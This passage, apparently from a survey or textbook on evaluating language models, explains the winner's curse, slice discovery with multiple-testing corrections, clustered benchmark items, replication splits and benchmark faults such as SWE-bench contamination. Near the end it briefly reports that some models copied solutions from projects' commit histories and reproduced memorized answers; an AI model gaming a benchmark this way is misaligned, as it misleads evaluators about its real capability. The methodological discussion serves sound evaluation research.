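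This is far too much when the prompts are similar. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) compares six ways of reporting the best prompt's score: no correction, a single split, a formula based on the raw number of prompts, a similar formula based on an effective number, cross-fitting, and a bootstrap. The tests used two small models and three tasks: judging the sentiment of a sentence, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, and sorting news stories by topic.

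A pool of similar candidates behaves like a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective number. The paper's two estimation methods gave effective numbers of only about 1.5 to 3.5 for pools of 105 to 111 prompts. The correction formula based on the raw number of prompts overcorrected so much that it did worse than no correction. Using the effective number instead gave the smallest mean squared error or tied for it.

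A correction can make a score less accurate. If a score is 5 points too high and the formula subtracts 15, the corrected score is 10 points too low. With an effective number of three, the formula would subtract about 7 points and leave the score only about 2 points too low.

The paper also presents correlation between prompts as the reason real pools have more bias than independent ones. In theory, correlation should reduce the bias, because luck that the prompts share doesn't change which of them wins. If two equally good prompts are tested on the same 100 items with a standard error of 5 points each, the winner's score will be about 2.8 points too high on average when their luck is independent, but only about 0.9 points too high when it has a correlation of 0.9. Xu and colleagues make the same point about leaderboards, where shared difficulty makes the gaps between models less noisy.

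The paper's own results also suggest that correlation reduces the bias. An effective number of three means that 105 prompts produce about as much overstatement as three independent ones, and much less than 105 independent ones. The raw-number formula overshot, which would not have happened if correlation had made the bias larger.

Correlation between items, such as questions about the same passage, increases the bias because it makes each score noisier. This effect does not depend on how similar the prompts are.

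The effective number of independent prompts is only a rough guide. The paper found an overstatement of 8.8 points for 100 prompts tested on 100 items in the subjectivity task. The standard error on 100 right-or-wrong items can't exceed 5 points, so 3.5 independent prompts would give an overstatement of less than 5 points. An overstatement of 8.8 points would take about 16 independent prompts.

How the effective number is estimated may explain part of the mismatch. One of the paper's two estimates is based on how much of the variation in results the prompts share. If every pair of prompts had a correlation of 0.5, this estimate would count 105 prompts as about four, but they would produce as much overstatement as 16 or 17 independent prompts. An evaluator who has the full table of results can avoid the problem by resampling whole rows, as RULER does, because this method doesn't need an effective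 number.

Prompts written by a language model were the most alike, with an effective number that was 2% to 4% of the raw number, compared with 14% to 24% for handwritten prompts and for paraphrases. This percentage tends to fall as a group gets larger, so the comparison is only fair between groups of similar size. Near-copies are easy to produce by accident. For example, in the language-model experiments of *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026), the smallest pools consist of a single prompting scheme run at two temperatures.

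Choosing among near-identical prompts overstates the winner's score only slightly, but it also does little to find a better prompt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* examines how to divide a fixed number of model answers between trying more prompts and testing on more items. When accuracy was already close to its ceiling, the best plan used almost all the answers to test on more items. When a task left substantial room for improvement, trying more prompts was still worthwhile, even though most of them were near-copies.

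## Can a split confirm a weakness found by searching through slices?

A split can confirm a weakness if the gap is very large or the slice contains hundreds of items. Most benchmark slices meet neither condition, so a weakness that fails to replicate may still be real. A benchmark can also be divided in practically endless ways, and an evaluator can't always say how many of them a search covered, a problem that leaderboards mostly avoid.

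### How tools search for slices

The simplest tools combine recorded properties (metadata) such as topic, length or language. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this works only if somebody recorded the category that matters.

Other tools cluster items by a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each input. This groups similar items even if they share no label, but someone still has to work out what each cluster means. *CB-SLICE* (2026) makes the clusters easier to interpret by using models that represent named concepts, though it needs complete and accurate concept labels. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a person checks whether selected errors belong to the same slice. On several slices of toxic comments, the best methods needed only 2% to 10% of the membership labels.

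A language model can also propose the slices. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one to describe the skill that each question tests, then clusters the descriptions into a tree that runs from broad skills to narrow ones. In the tree for the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions correctly on combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry. *EvalTree* runs a statistical test at each branch for accuracy below a chosen threshold, without correcting for the number of branches.

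Zeng and colleagues randomly split their benchmarks and found that accuracy on the flagged skills generally stayed below the threshold on the held-out questions. Their comparison with other tools is less convincing because, for each number of weaknesses, they plot the lowest held-out accuracy from any setting of a tool. They therefore use the same held-out questions to choose the setting and to measure its result.

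EvalTree builds its tree without using information about which answers were wrong. TextDiff, a rival tool, shows a language model some failures and some successes and prompts it to describe what distinguishes them. Evaluators can't correct for the number of tests, because they can't count the explanations the model might have proposed if the errors had been different, but they can still test the one it did propose on held-out items.

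### Slice Finder and sequential testing

Slice Finder, an early tool described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), searched for slices and tested them on the same data. Each slice is defined by one or more properties, such as country = Germany and gender = male. The search starts with single properties and adds another only where the simpler slice wasn't already a problem. Slice Finder reports a slice if the model does significantly worse on it than on the rest of the data and the difference is large enough.

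The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all L slices from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r / L,

and reports the first r slices, where q is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept. With 20 slices and q = 5%, a single bad slice needs a p-value of 0.0025, the same as with a Bonferroni correction. If five slices look bad, the fifth only needs 0.0125.

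This requires knowing L in advance, but Slice Finder users can keep searching for as long as they like. Chung and colleagues therefore use alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of false-alarm probability. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Their version uses the whole budget on every test because the search begins with the largest slices and they expect most real problems to turn up early.

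But the budget doesn't cover the whole search. Slice Finder first discards every slice whose measured difference is too small, and those slices use none of the budget. In most of the experiments the minimum was 0.4 standard deviations. A slice of 50 items that reaches this minimum by chance has a p-value of about 0.002, so it easily passes a 5% test. Out of 1,000 slices of that size with no real weakness, two or three would get through, and the procedure would never count the rest.

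### Searching one part and testing on another

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) separates the search for weak subgroups from the test of whether they are weak. Its method works on models that sort records into two classes, such as people with high and low incomes. The researchers randomly divided each dataset into four parts, for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing them and evaluating the results. The search covers combinations of up to four properties. To test a subgroup, SubROC draws 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance from the testing part and counts how many the model performs at least as badly on. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid however the subgroups overlap.

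The table compares a basic search for the worst subgroups with the full method, which favors larger and more balanced subgroups. Performance is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset | Records | Basic search: average size of top five | Basic search: significant | Full method: average size of top five | Full method: significant |
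|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval | 690 | 29 | 0 of 5 | none | 0 of 41 |

The basic search mostly found tiny groups with very poor results, and nearly all of them failed the test, as expected when selecting from thousands of small groups. The full method found subgroups that passed, but only on large datasets. Almost none passed when the discovery split had fewer than 2,500 records, and many language-model benchmarks are smaller than that.

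SubROC's test is slightly too lenient. With 100 subgroups, a single finding needs a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass, which is too small to measure by comparison with 1,000 random groups. SubROC records a p-value of zero when a subgroup does worse than all 1,000, so that subgroup passes. If 100 subgroups had no real weakness and were independent, the chance of at least one passing this way would be about 10%, twice the 5% target.

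### JANUS and its decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, apply a split to language models. Their procedure, JANUS, tests a fixed list of yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long:

1. Fix the properties before looking at the errors, and divide the items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, subtract the error rate on discovery items without it from the rate on items with it.
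3. Make decoys by picking properties at random and shuffling their yes/no labels among the items. A decoy has as many "yes" items as the original but no real connection to the errors.
4. Use the decoys to set a threshold for the size of the gap, and carry forward every property that reaches it.
5. Confirm a property if its gap on the holdout set has the same sign and is at least 10 points, with enough items in both groups.

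For a threshold τ, let R(τ) be the number of real properties that reach it and D(τ) the number of decoys that do. With L properties and K decoys, the estimated share of false findings is

(L / K) × D(τ) / R(τ).

JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which an estimated 10% or less of its findings are false. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, each decoy that reaches the threshold counts as 0.41 false findings.

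The researchers ran three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. One used a controlled task in which the model had to find a renewal code in a set of linked tables. The researchers designed some questions to require three lookups instead of one. The other two audits used samples from MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents.

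JANUS confirmed six patterns in the controlled task and none in the other two. The strongest was the planted difficulty, with error rates of 65% on long lookup chains and 7.5% on short ones. Four more were combinations that included a long chain, so these five amount to one weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of their tables.

The winner's curse appears even among these confirmed patterns. The three largest discovery gaps, of 67, 55 and 44 points, shrank to 48, 42 and 34 on the holdout set, while the three smaller ones grew. An earlier analysis of LongBench v2 with a different split gave a clearer example. Of 34 properties, 20 had discovery gaps of at least 10 points, but only one exceeded 95% of the decoys. The error rate on questions about documents dense with names and similar phrases was 36 points lower in discovery but only 5 points lower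 on the holdout set.

Three of those 20 properties would have passed the holdout check if JANUS had skipped the decoys. With only 58 holdout items, a property that makes no difference has roughly a 22% chance of showing a 10-point gap in the right direction, so we would expect four or five of the 20 to pass by luck. Three passes are therefore not good evidence that any of these properties matters.

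### False reports and missed weaknesses

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors among the items 50,000 times, which removed any real pattern. They also planted a single real gap in simulated data to see how often JANUS would find it. The table compares JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at q = 10% followed by the same holdout check.

| | Controlled task | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
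|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and holdout items | 80 and 80 | 75 and 75 | 55 and 60 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Decoys | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Patterns confirmed in the audit | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of any false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of any false report, Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a real 5-point gap | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
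| Chance that JANUS confirms a real 10-point gap | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a real 15-point gap | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |
| Gap needed for 80% power (points) | 36–37 | 36–37 | 46–47 |

JANUS gave more false reports on the LongBench configuration because it had too few decoys. If the largest gap among the tested properties exceeds the gaps of all 100 decoys, the estimated share of false findings is zero and the property goes forward. If the gaps of 41 meaningless properties and 100 decoys were independent draws, one of the properties would have the largest gap 29% of the time. In the shuffled data, at least one property went forward 23% of the time, and at least one also passed the holdout check 8.5% of the time. In a separate run, increasing the decoys from 100 to 1,000 lowered the chance of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%, still more than twice the Benjamini–Hochberg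 figure.

There is little reason to prefer the decoys. For fixed yes/no properties, an analyst can calculate exact p-values and apply Benjamini–Hochberg to them. In these audits, that method selected the same six patterns, and it selected none on the public benchmarks. Benjamini–Hochberg can be less strict than an uncorrected 5% test, which selected only four of the six. With ten properties and q = 10%, the sixth-smallest p-value only has to be below 0.06.

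The power figures matter more for interpreting the two empty results. If a property adds 10 points to the error rate, an audit the size of the LongBench one will fail to confirm it 98.5% of the time, compared with over 99% if the property makes no difference. A failure to confirm is therefore almost no evidence against a moderate weakness. It is better evidence against a very large one, since a single 50-point gap between two equal groups on LongBench v2 would probably have shown up.

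Most of the power is lost in discovery. With 75 holdout items, a real 10-point gap would pass the holdout check about half the time, so a 3.7% chance of confirmation implies that only about 7% of such gaps get through discovery. Adding items would help with discovery, but a real 10-point gap would still pass the holdout check only about half the time, because the check requires an observed gap of at least 10 points. If half the holdout items have the property and the error rate without it is 40%, passing the check 80% of the time takes about 275 holdout items for a 15-point gap and about 1,700 for a 12-point gap.

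JANUS also can't find a weakness that isn't on its list. SliceLine, a tool that searches combinations of properties, found a LongBench slice, defined by three properties together, with 93% errors, compared with 51% overall. JANUS didn't test that combination, so its empty audit doesn't show that the slice is a product of the search, though it may well be.

Across 200 random splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern in all 200 and the pattern about rows near the ends of tables in 144. It confirmed no pattern in 197 of the splits for MuSiQue and 194 of the splits for LongBench v2.

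### Wrong descriptions of real errors

A slice that a tool finds by clustering also needs a description, and the description can be wrong even if every error in the cluster is real. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave 15 participants sets of 20 photos on which an object-detection model did badly. Two slice-discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, chose some of the sets, and others were random samples of errors. For each set, participants described the kind of photo they thought the model did worse on.

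The researchers then collected up to 40 photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching photos, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors, and only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The photos came from the pool that the tools had searched, so this mainly tested whether a description held beyond the 20 photos on display.

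Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were no more likely to be correct, at 60% compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the tools pick out the failures within a group. Suppose a model misses a few stop signs in snow but detects most of them. A tool that collects the misses will produce a coherent set of snowy photos, and the user will wrongly conclude that the model can't handle snow. People also disagreed about what they saw. For 75% of the tools' slices, at least one of three participants gave a different description from the others.

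A gap can replicate and still be misinterpreted. On Chatbot Arena, Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of sensitive conversations. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A replication with the same kind of voters would probably have confirmed the low ranking but wouldn't have shown that GPT-4 was less capable.

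### Hidden subgroups in clinical AI

Medical imaging has datasets large enough for a split to work well. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They used a simplified version of Domino to form 15 clusters from 22,263 validation images, then assigned 22,281 separate test images to those clusters without using the diagnoses. They compared each cluster's accuracy with that of all the other test images, applying a Bonferroni correction.

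Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 clusters and ranged from 61% to 92%. Across the 17 groups defined by metadata such as age, sex and race, it differed significantly in 8 and ranged from 80% to 94%. As a check with known answers, the researchers also added two artificial marks to the images, more often in those of diseased patients. The clustering separated all four combinations of the marks, although it had no information about them.

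The worst cluster is less of a discovery than it seems. The model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in it but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones, so it labeled almost every image "enlarged". Because the clustering used the model's predictions as an input, this cluster may largely be a collection of confident positive predictions, 61% of which were right. The gap is real and useful for deciding which predictions a doctor should check, but it doesn't identify a type of patient, and the researchers found no recorded property that explained it.

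Another weak cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on diseased and healthy patients) from 70.0% to 73.2% on the 200 images labeled for pacemakers. With so few images, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same design, found a cluster of skin lesions on which a cancer detector was right only 5% of the time. The cluster had 721 benign lesions, enough to establish that the detector gave many false alarms, but only 17 malignant ones, too few to measure how many cancers it would miss.

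### Split the data or test every slice on all of it?

The alternative to a split is to test every slice on the whole dataset and control the false discovery rate. Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, compared these approaches on artificial data with 2,000 records and one planted pattern. The pattern covered 400 records, 60% of which belonged to one class, compared with 50% overall. When the target was a 5% chance of any false positive, a test based on shuffling the class labels found the pattern in almost all of 100 datasets, and a Bonferroni correction found it in 44. A split found it less often than either but gave the fewest false positives. The split also had the lowest power when the false discovery rate was controlled instead.

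The planted pattern has a p-value of about 0.00001 on all 2,000 records but only about 0.002 on half of them.

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) nevertheless recommends a holdout as a way to gain power when the number of possible patterns is huge. The disagreement may depend on which patterns the correction counts. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) describes a correction that counts every possible pattern up to a chosen length, which can make it very severe. Liu and colleagues counted only patterns that covered enough records to be worth testing.

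As in Cox's example with ten groups, the full dataset usually gives more power if the analyst can list the slices. Suppose there are 1,000 slices and one has a real gap of five standard errors. A Benjamini–Hochberg test at 5% on all the data will find it a little over 80% of the time. Searching half the data and testing the three worst slices on the other half will find it about 60% of the time. In the MuSiQue audit, testing the seven properties on all 150 questions at q = 5% would have given 80% power for a gap of about 28 points, instead of 36 or 37. Most weaknesses an evaluator would care about are far smaller than that, so the test would still be likely to miss them.

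An evaluator with a small benchmark and a short, fixed list of slices should therefore test them all on the full data, then shrink the estimated gaps. A split is better when the dataset is large, when the size of the gap matters as much as its existence, or when a person or a language model came up with the slice after reading the errors. In the last case, JANUS needs a third set of items to supply those errors, because its decoys show how large a gap luck can produce when a property is chosen without looking at errors in the discovery or holdout set.

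## When is a held-out half really independent?

A replication split only works if its chance errors are independent of those in the discovery split. Drawing items at random doesn't guarantee this, because benchmark items often come in families. Several questions may share a passage or a template, several tasks may come from one code repository, and a long conversation may supply hundreds of turns. If the evaluator assigns items one by one, members of the same family end up in both splits, and the same chance error can produce a finding in the discovery split and then confirm it in the replication split.

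*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 200 harm-related questions. Of these, 66 are about laboratory protocols, and they form only 28 groups of near-copies. Ten of the groups have more than one question, and the largest has 12. If an evaluator assigned each question to the discovery or held-out half by coin flip, the chance of doing so without splitting any of the ten groups would be about 1 in 275 billion.

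### How much is a cluster worth?

Statisticians call such a family a cluster. How much precision the clustering costs depends on the cluster's size, m, and the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters, not within them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, from the statistician Leslie Kish:

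design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect.

If ρ is 0, clustering doesn't increase the standard error. If ρ is 1, every item in a cluster gives the same result, so the cluster counts as one item. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, ten about each of 50 passages, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 135 independent ones. For a model with a 30% error rate, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 if all 500 questions were independent.

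Real benchmarks can be much worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ is about 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, so its thousands of questions provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The 95% interval around a score of 75% widens from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. When each rule counts as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between top models shows a significant difference.

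Models that answer the same questions share this chance variation, so *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people, widens its intervals for comparisons between prompts but not between models.

### Why whole clusters belong on one side

Take the 20 slices of 50 items again, all with a true error rate of 30%, but now suppose that each slice consists of ten questions about each of five passages, with ρ = 0.3. An evaluator who splits every passage's questions evenly gets 25 items per slice in each half. The luck of the individual questions differs between the halves, but the luck of the passages is the same. The correlation between the two halves' chance errors is

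ρ / (ρ + 2(1 − ρ)/m) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 0.68.

The slice that scores lowest by chance will look about 25 points worse than average in the discovery half. It will still look about 17 points worse in the replication half, even though the model has no weakness on that slice when tested on new passages. A slice like this would pass the ordinary 5% significance test roughly half the time.

Assigning each whole passage to one half removes the luck that the two halves would otherwise share. It also leaves only two or three passages per slice in each half, which makes the standard error 16 to 20 points. That is too noisy to be useful, but five passages were too few to support a general claim even before the split. The analysis also has to account for the clusters, for example by resampling whole clusters, as *evalci* does.

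The right cluster to split by depends on how far the claim should extend. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from 12 repositories, and an evaluator making a claim about coding in general needs to keep all of a repository's tasks in the same half. An evaluator interested only in Django, one of the 12, could split Django's tasks between the halves instead, but the result would provide little evidence about other projects.

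### Turns of the same conversation

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, studied 11,639 message-reply pairs from 202 conversations between people and four AI chatbots. A language model labeled the pairs for three properties, including whether the reply was manipulative. Schessl then tested whether 66 automatic measurements of the text were associated with those labels, in 113 combinations.

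When the tests treated every pair as independent, 65 associations were significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Schessl repeated them with two allowances for dependence. One is an effective sample size for a measurement x and a label y taken turn after turn:

n × (1 − ρₓρᵧ) / (1 + ρₓρᵧ),

where ρₓ and ρᵧ are the correlations between one turn and the next. With 200 turns and correlations of 0.8 and 0.33, the effective sample is about 116, and a p-value of 0.034 becomes 0.11. The other allowance is to resample whole conversations. An association had to pass both tests, and 30 of the 65, or 46.2%, failed.

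The formula alone would have passed all 65, so the resampling made the difference. Resampling accounts for differences between conversations, which the formula ignores. One measurement had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label over 11,395 pairs, which would be overwhelming evidence in an ordinary test. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from both the measurement and the label, the correlation was 0.024. Most of the association came from differences between conversations, and there were only 202 conversations. The p-value from resampling was 0.059.

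An association that fails the stricter, dependence-aware test may still be real, because that test has less power. Replication is a better check. Schessl had set aside 50 conversations, 36 of them strictly unseen. Ordinary tests found 56 associations in the other 152 conversations, and 35 of these also passed the dependence-aware test. In the 36 unseen conversations, 10 of those 35 replicated (28.6%), compared with 2 of the 21 that had failed the dependence-aware test (9.5%).

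This slightly favors the dependence-aware test. The associations overlap heavily, so 10 of 35 against 2 of 21 is weaker evidence than it would be for separate findings, and Schessl gives no significance level for the difference. Low power probably explains many of the failures, since 32 of the 35 and 18 of the 21 kept their direction. Schessl also decided how to process the data after seeing the first held-out results, and another way of processing it gives a failure rate of 36.1% instead of 46.2%.

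The biggest limitation is that all the conversations came from four users, one of whom supplied 79.1% of the pairs. The split was by conversation rather than by user, so one user's habits could produce an association in both parts. Eight of the 35 associations that survived in the full data changed sign when Schessl left out one user or another.

The failure rate can also be much lower than 46.2%. In three public collections of conversations between humans, it was 0%, 0% and 5.3%. Each collection had at least a thousand conversations, and the labels hardly persisted from one turn to the next.

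### Holding out whole clusters

Wang and Song (2026) had far more independent units in *When the Text Is Silent*. They tested whether language models fill in missing facts from memory when labeling texts. If a text mentions only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, the correct label for her occupation is "cannot determine", even though the model learned in training that she is a musician. For each of 995 public figures, they put the famous name and up to four control names into identical texts. Each famous name and its controls formed one cluster.

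In one study, researchers assigned 300 clusters to exploration and 695 to confirmation before collecting any data. They searched the first group, locked ten predictions for each of three models, and tested them once on the second group. Of the 30 predictions, 29 held up.

That is a good result, but the test was easier than 29 out of 30 suggests. At least ten of the predictions were that nothing would happen, and these counted as successes if the result was nonsignificant. Two more were that a safeguard would remove an effect covered by another prediction. Both safeguards reduced that effect to zero, so their estimates were the original estimate with the sign reversed.

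A smaller confirmation set would probably have been enough for the main finding. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation more often for famous names than for invented ones, by 18.6 percentage points in the exploration clusters and 16.3 in the confirmation clusters. The prediction that failed concerned a much subtler effect, the extra points that a famous name adds to a job applicant's leadership rating on a ten-point scale. This effect fell from 0.36 in the exploration clusters to 0.15 in the confirmation clusters, where it was no longer significant after correction for multiple testing. The full-sample estimate of 0.22 still includes the inflated exploration data.

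### Splits that researchers won't call held out

In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) looked for favoritism in 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2019 to 2025. They divided the submissions into a discovery half and a confirmatory half, but claim only that the split is "an internal replication device". The halves are not fully independent, because an author can have papers in both and the team wrote its data-processing code with access to all the submissions.

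Their results support the caution. At equal review scores, papers with a female author had a 2.6-point higher acceptance rate in one half and a 0.6-point lower rate in the other, and both differences were statistically significant. Significant results in opposite directions suggest the standard errors were too small. The researchers clustered them by conference year, and seven clusters are too few for the usual calculation to be reliable.

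They also found that papers without an author from a top-25 institution had lower acceptance rates, by 0.5 points in one half and 1.6 in the other. This replicated by the usual standard, but neither gap passed a stricter test that shuffled the institution labels within each year. They then examined ICLR 2026, whose data they had not collected when they registered their plan. The gap there was 2.8 points and passed the shuffling test (p = 0.033), so the new year of submissions was better evidence than the second half of the old ones.

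Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, concede something similar about a system that designs RNA molecules to fold into target shapes. When they call a scoring program "held out", they mean only that the system didn't use it while searching for designs. They had tuned the system on the same 60 targets they report results for, and their split doesn't keep structurally similar targets apart.

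### What is new in the replication?

Keeping each cluster entirely within one half removes the sampling error that the two halves would otherwise share, but it can't remove a fault that affects every item. To find such a fault, the evaluator has to change its suspected cause.

| What is new | What the replication can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers to the same items | Luck in one run of the model | Unlucky or faulty items |
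| Items from the same benchmark | Luck in the choice of items | Contamination, faulty answer keys, a biased judge |
| Prompts | Findings that depend on one wording | Faulty items and scoring |
| Judges | One judge's errors | Errors that the judges share |
| Models | Findings peculiar to one model | Faults that affect every model |
| Benchmark | Contamination and faulty scoring in the old benchmark | Faults that both benchmarks share |

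Collecting new answers to the same prompts is the easiest kind of replication and usually the weakest. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 scenarios, but counting every repeated run separately would give 6,750 observations. Because the repeats are nearly identical, the standard errors would be about 5.5 times too small. In *Who Gets Named*, where answers varied more, 2,400 answers to 120 prompts gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

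New wording can enlarge a finding or make it disappear. When Wang and Song told GPT-5.6 Luna that it would earn a bonus for every specific label, the gap for occupations rose from 17.0 points to 29.3. When they added a reminder that the person might share a name with a celebrity, the gap disappeared. But the wording in a held-out half has to be substantially different to provide this kind of test. Safety evaluators often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. A fresh batch from the same templates may therefore add little independent evidence.

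Asking the same judge again doesn't help much either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of an answer by the same language model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using a different judge can reveal much more. Chen and colleagues' RNA design system solved 43 of 60 targets according to the scoring program it used during its search. A second program confirmed two of those 43 designs, and only one satisfied all three programs in the study. The second program confirmed 26 of another tool's designs for the same 43 targets, so it wasn't rejecting everything.

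Even three judges may not give three independent judgments. The RNA programs rely on the same thermodynamic parameters, and two of them agreed far more often than expected by chance. Language-model judges that share a preference for long answers would likewise make the same mistakes, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Testing a finding on other models shows how general it is. GPT-5.6 Luna filled in occupations, ages and countries from memory, but the other two models in the study did not. This difference limits the claim to Luna without casting doubt on it. Before running the replication, the evaluator should decide whether the claim is about one model or about language models in general.

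Testing a finding on a new benchmark changes the most at once, so a failure to replicate is hard to interpret. The original finding may have been luck, or it may hold only for the original kind of item, much as some genetic findings failed to replicate in people of different ancestry. A successful replication may also be weaker evidence than it seems, because model rankings on different benchmarks can be strongly correlated. Across 4,576 models, *BenchScope* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 between rankings on the benchmarks BBH and MMLU-Pro. It estimates that a leaderboard of six benchmarks contains only about 1.7 independent signals.

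### A false conclusion that would replicate

A split within one benchmark can't detect faults shared by the tasks in both halves, as SWE-bench Verified shows. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

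One task concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never gives that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Suppose an evaluator sees a model repeatedly fail tasks in the discovery split that call for a new function, and concludes that the model is bad at writing new functions. If many of those tasks have this fault, about half of the faulty ones will be in the replication split. The apparent weakness will then replicate, perhaps with a tiny p-value, even though the conclusion is false.

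The same goes for overall scores. A random split would put about 41 of the 82 faulty tasks in each half. A model that wrote a correct solution to every task could lose up to about 16 points on the full benchmark and about as many in each half.

Contamination, when a model has seen the test material in training, can inflate scores in the same repeatable way. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of Django that had introduced it.

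If an equally capable model without such memories failed all 31, GPT-5.2 would lead it by 6.2 points overall and by about as much in each half. Assigning each repository entirely to one half wouldn't help if the models had trained on all 12. A winner's-curse correction wouldn't help either, and RULER's 0.9-point adjustment to the top score is much smaller than this lead.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination and no model had reproduced a complete solution word for word. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. Engineers had judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, and an automated review had found 200. Some tests were too strict, as before, while others were so weak that incomplete solutions passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding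 test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Changing benchmarks reduced one problem, but another remains because both benchmarks take their tasks and tests from existing software projects. Developers usually write those tests to check one particular change, not every valid way of making it.

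Reading the failures can reveal faults that another split would miss. Since 59.4% of the audited tasks were faulty, a random sample of five of them would have included at least one faulty task about 99% of the time, although it might take an experienced engineer to recognize the fault.

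## What if the search was hidden, or the held-out items are used again?

A winner's-curse correction depends on knowing which candidates the winner beat, and developers often don't disclose them. A replication split only works if nobody has already used its items to make choices, but good test items are expensive, so people reuse them.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented hidden search took place on Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. The Arena let a few large companies test many variants at once and publish only the score they preferred. Google had ten private variants in the same period, and academic labs had none. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes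 on the leaderboard, as they disclose.)

The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's variants, so they couldn't measure how much the search inflated the published score. Instead, they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a 95% interval of about ±21 points, so chance could easily produce the 17-point gap. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average, though this excess would shrink as more users voted.

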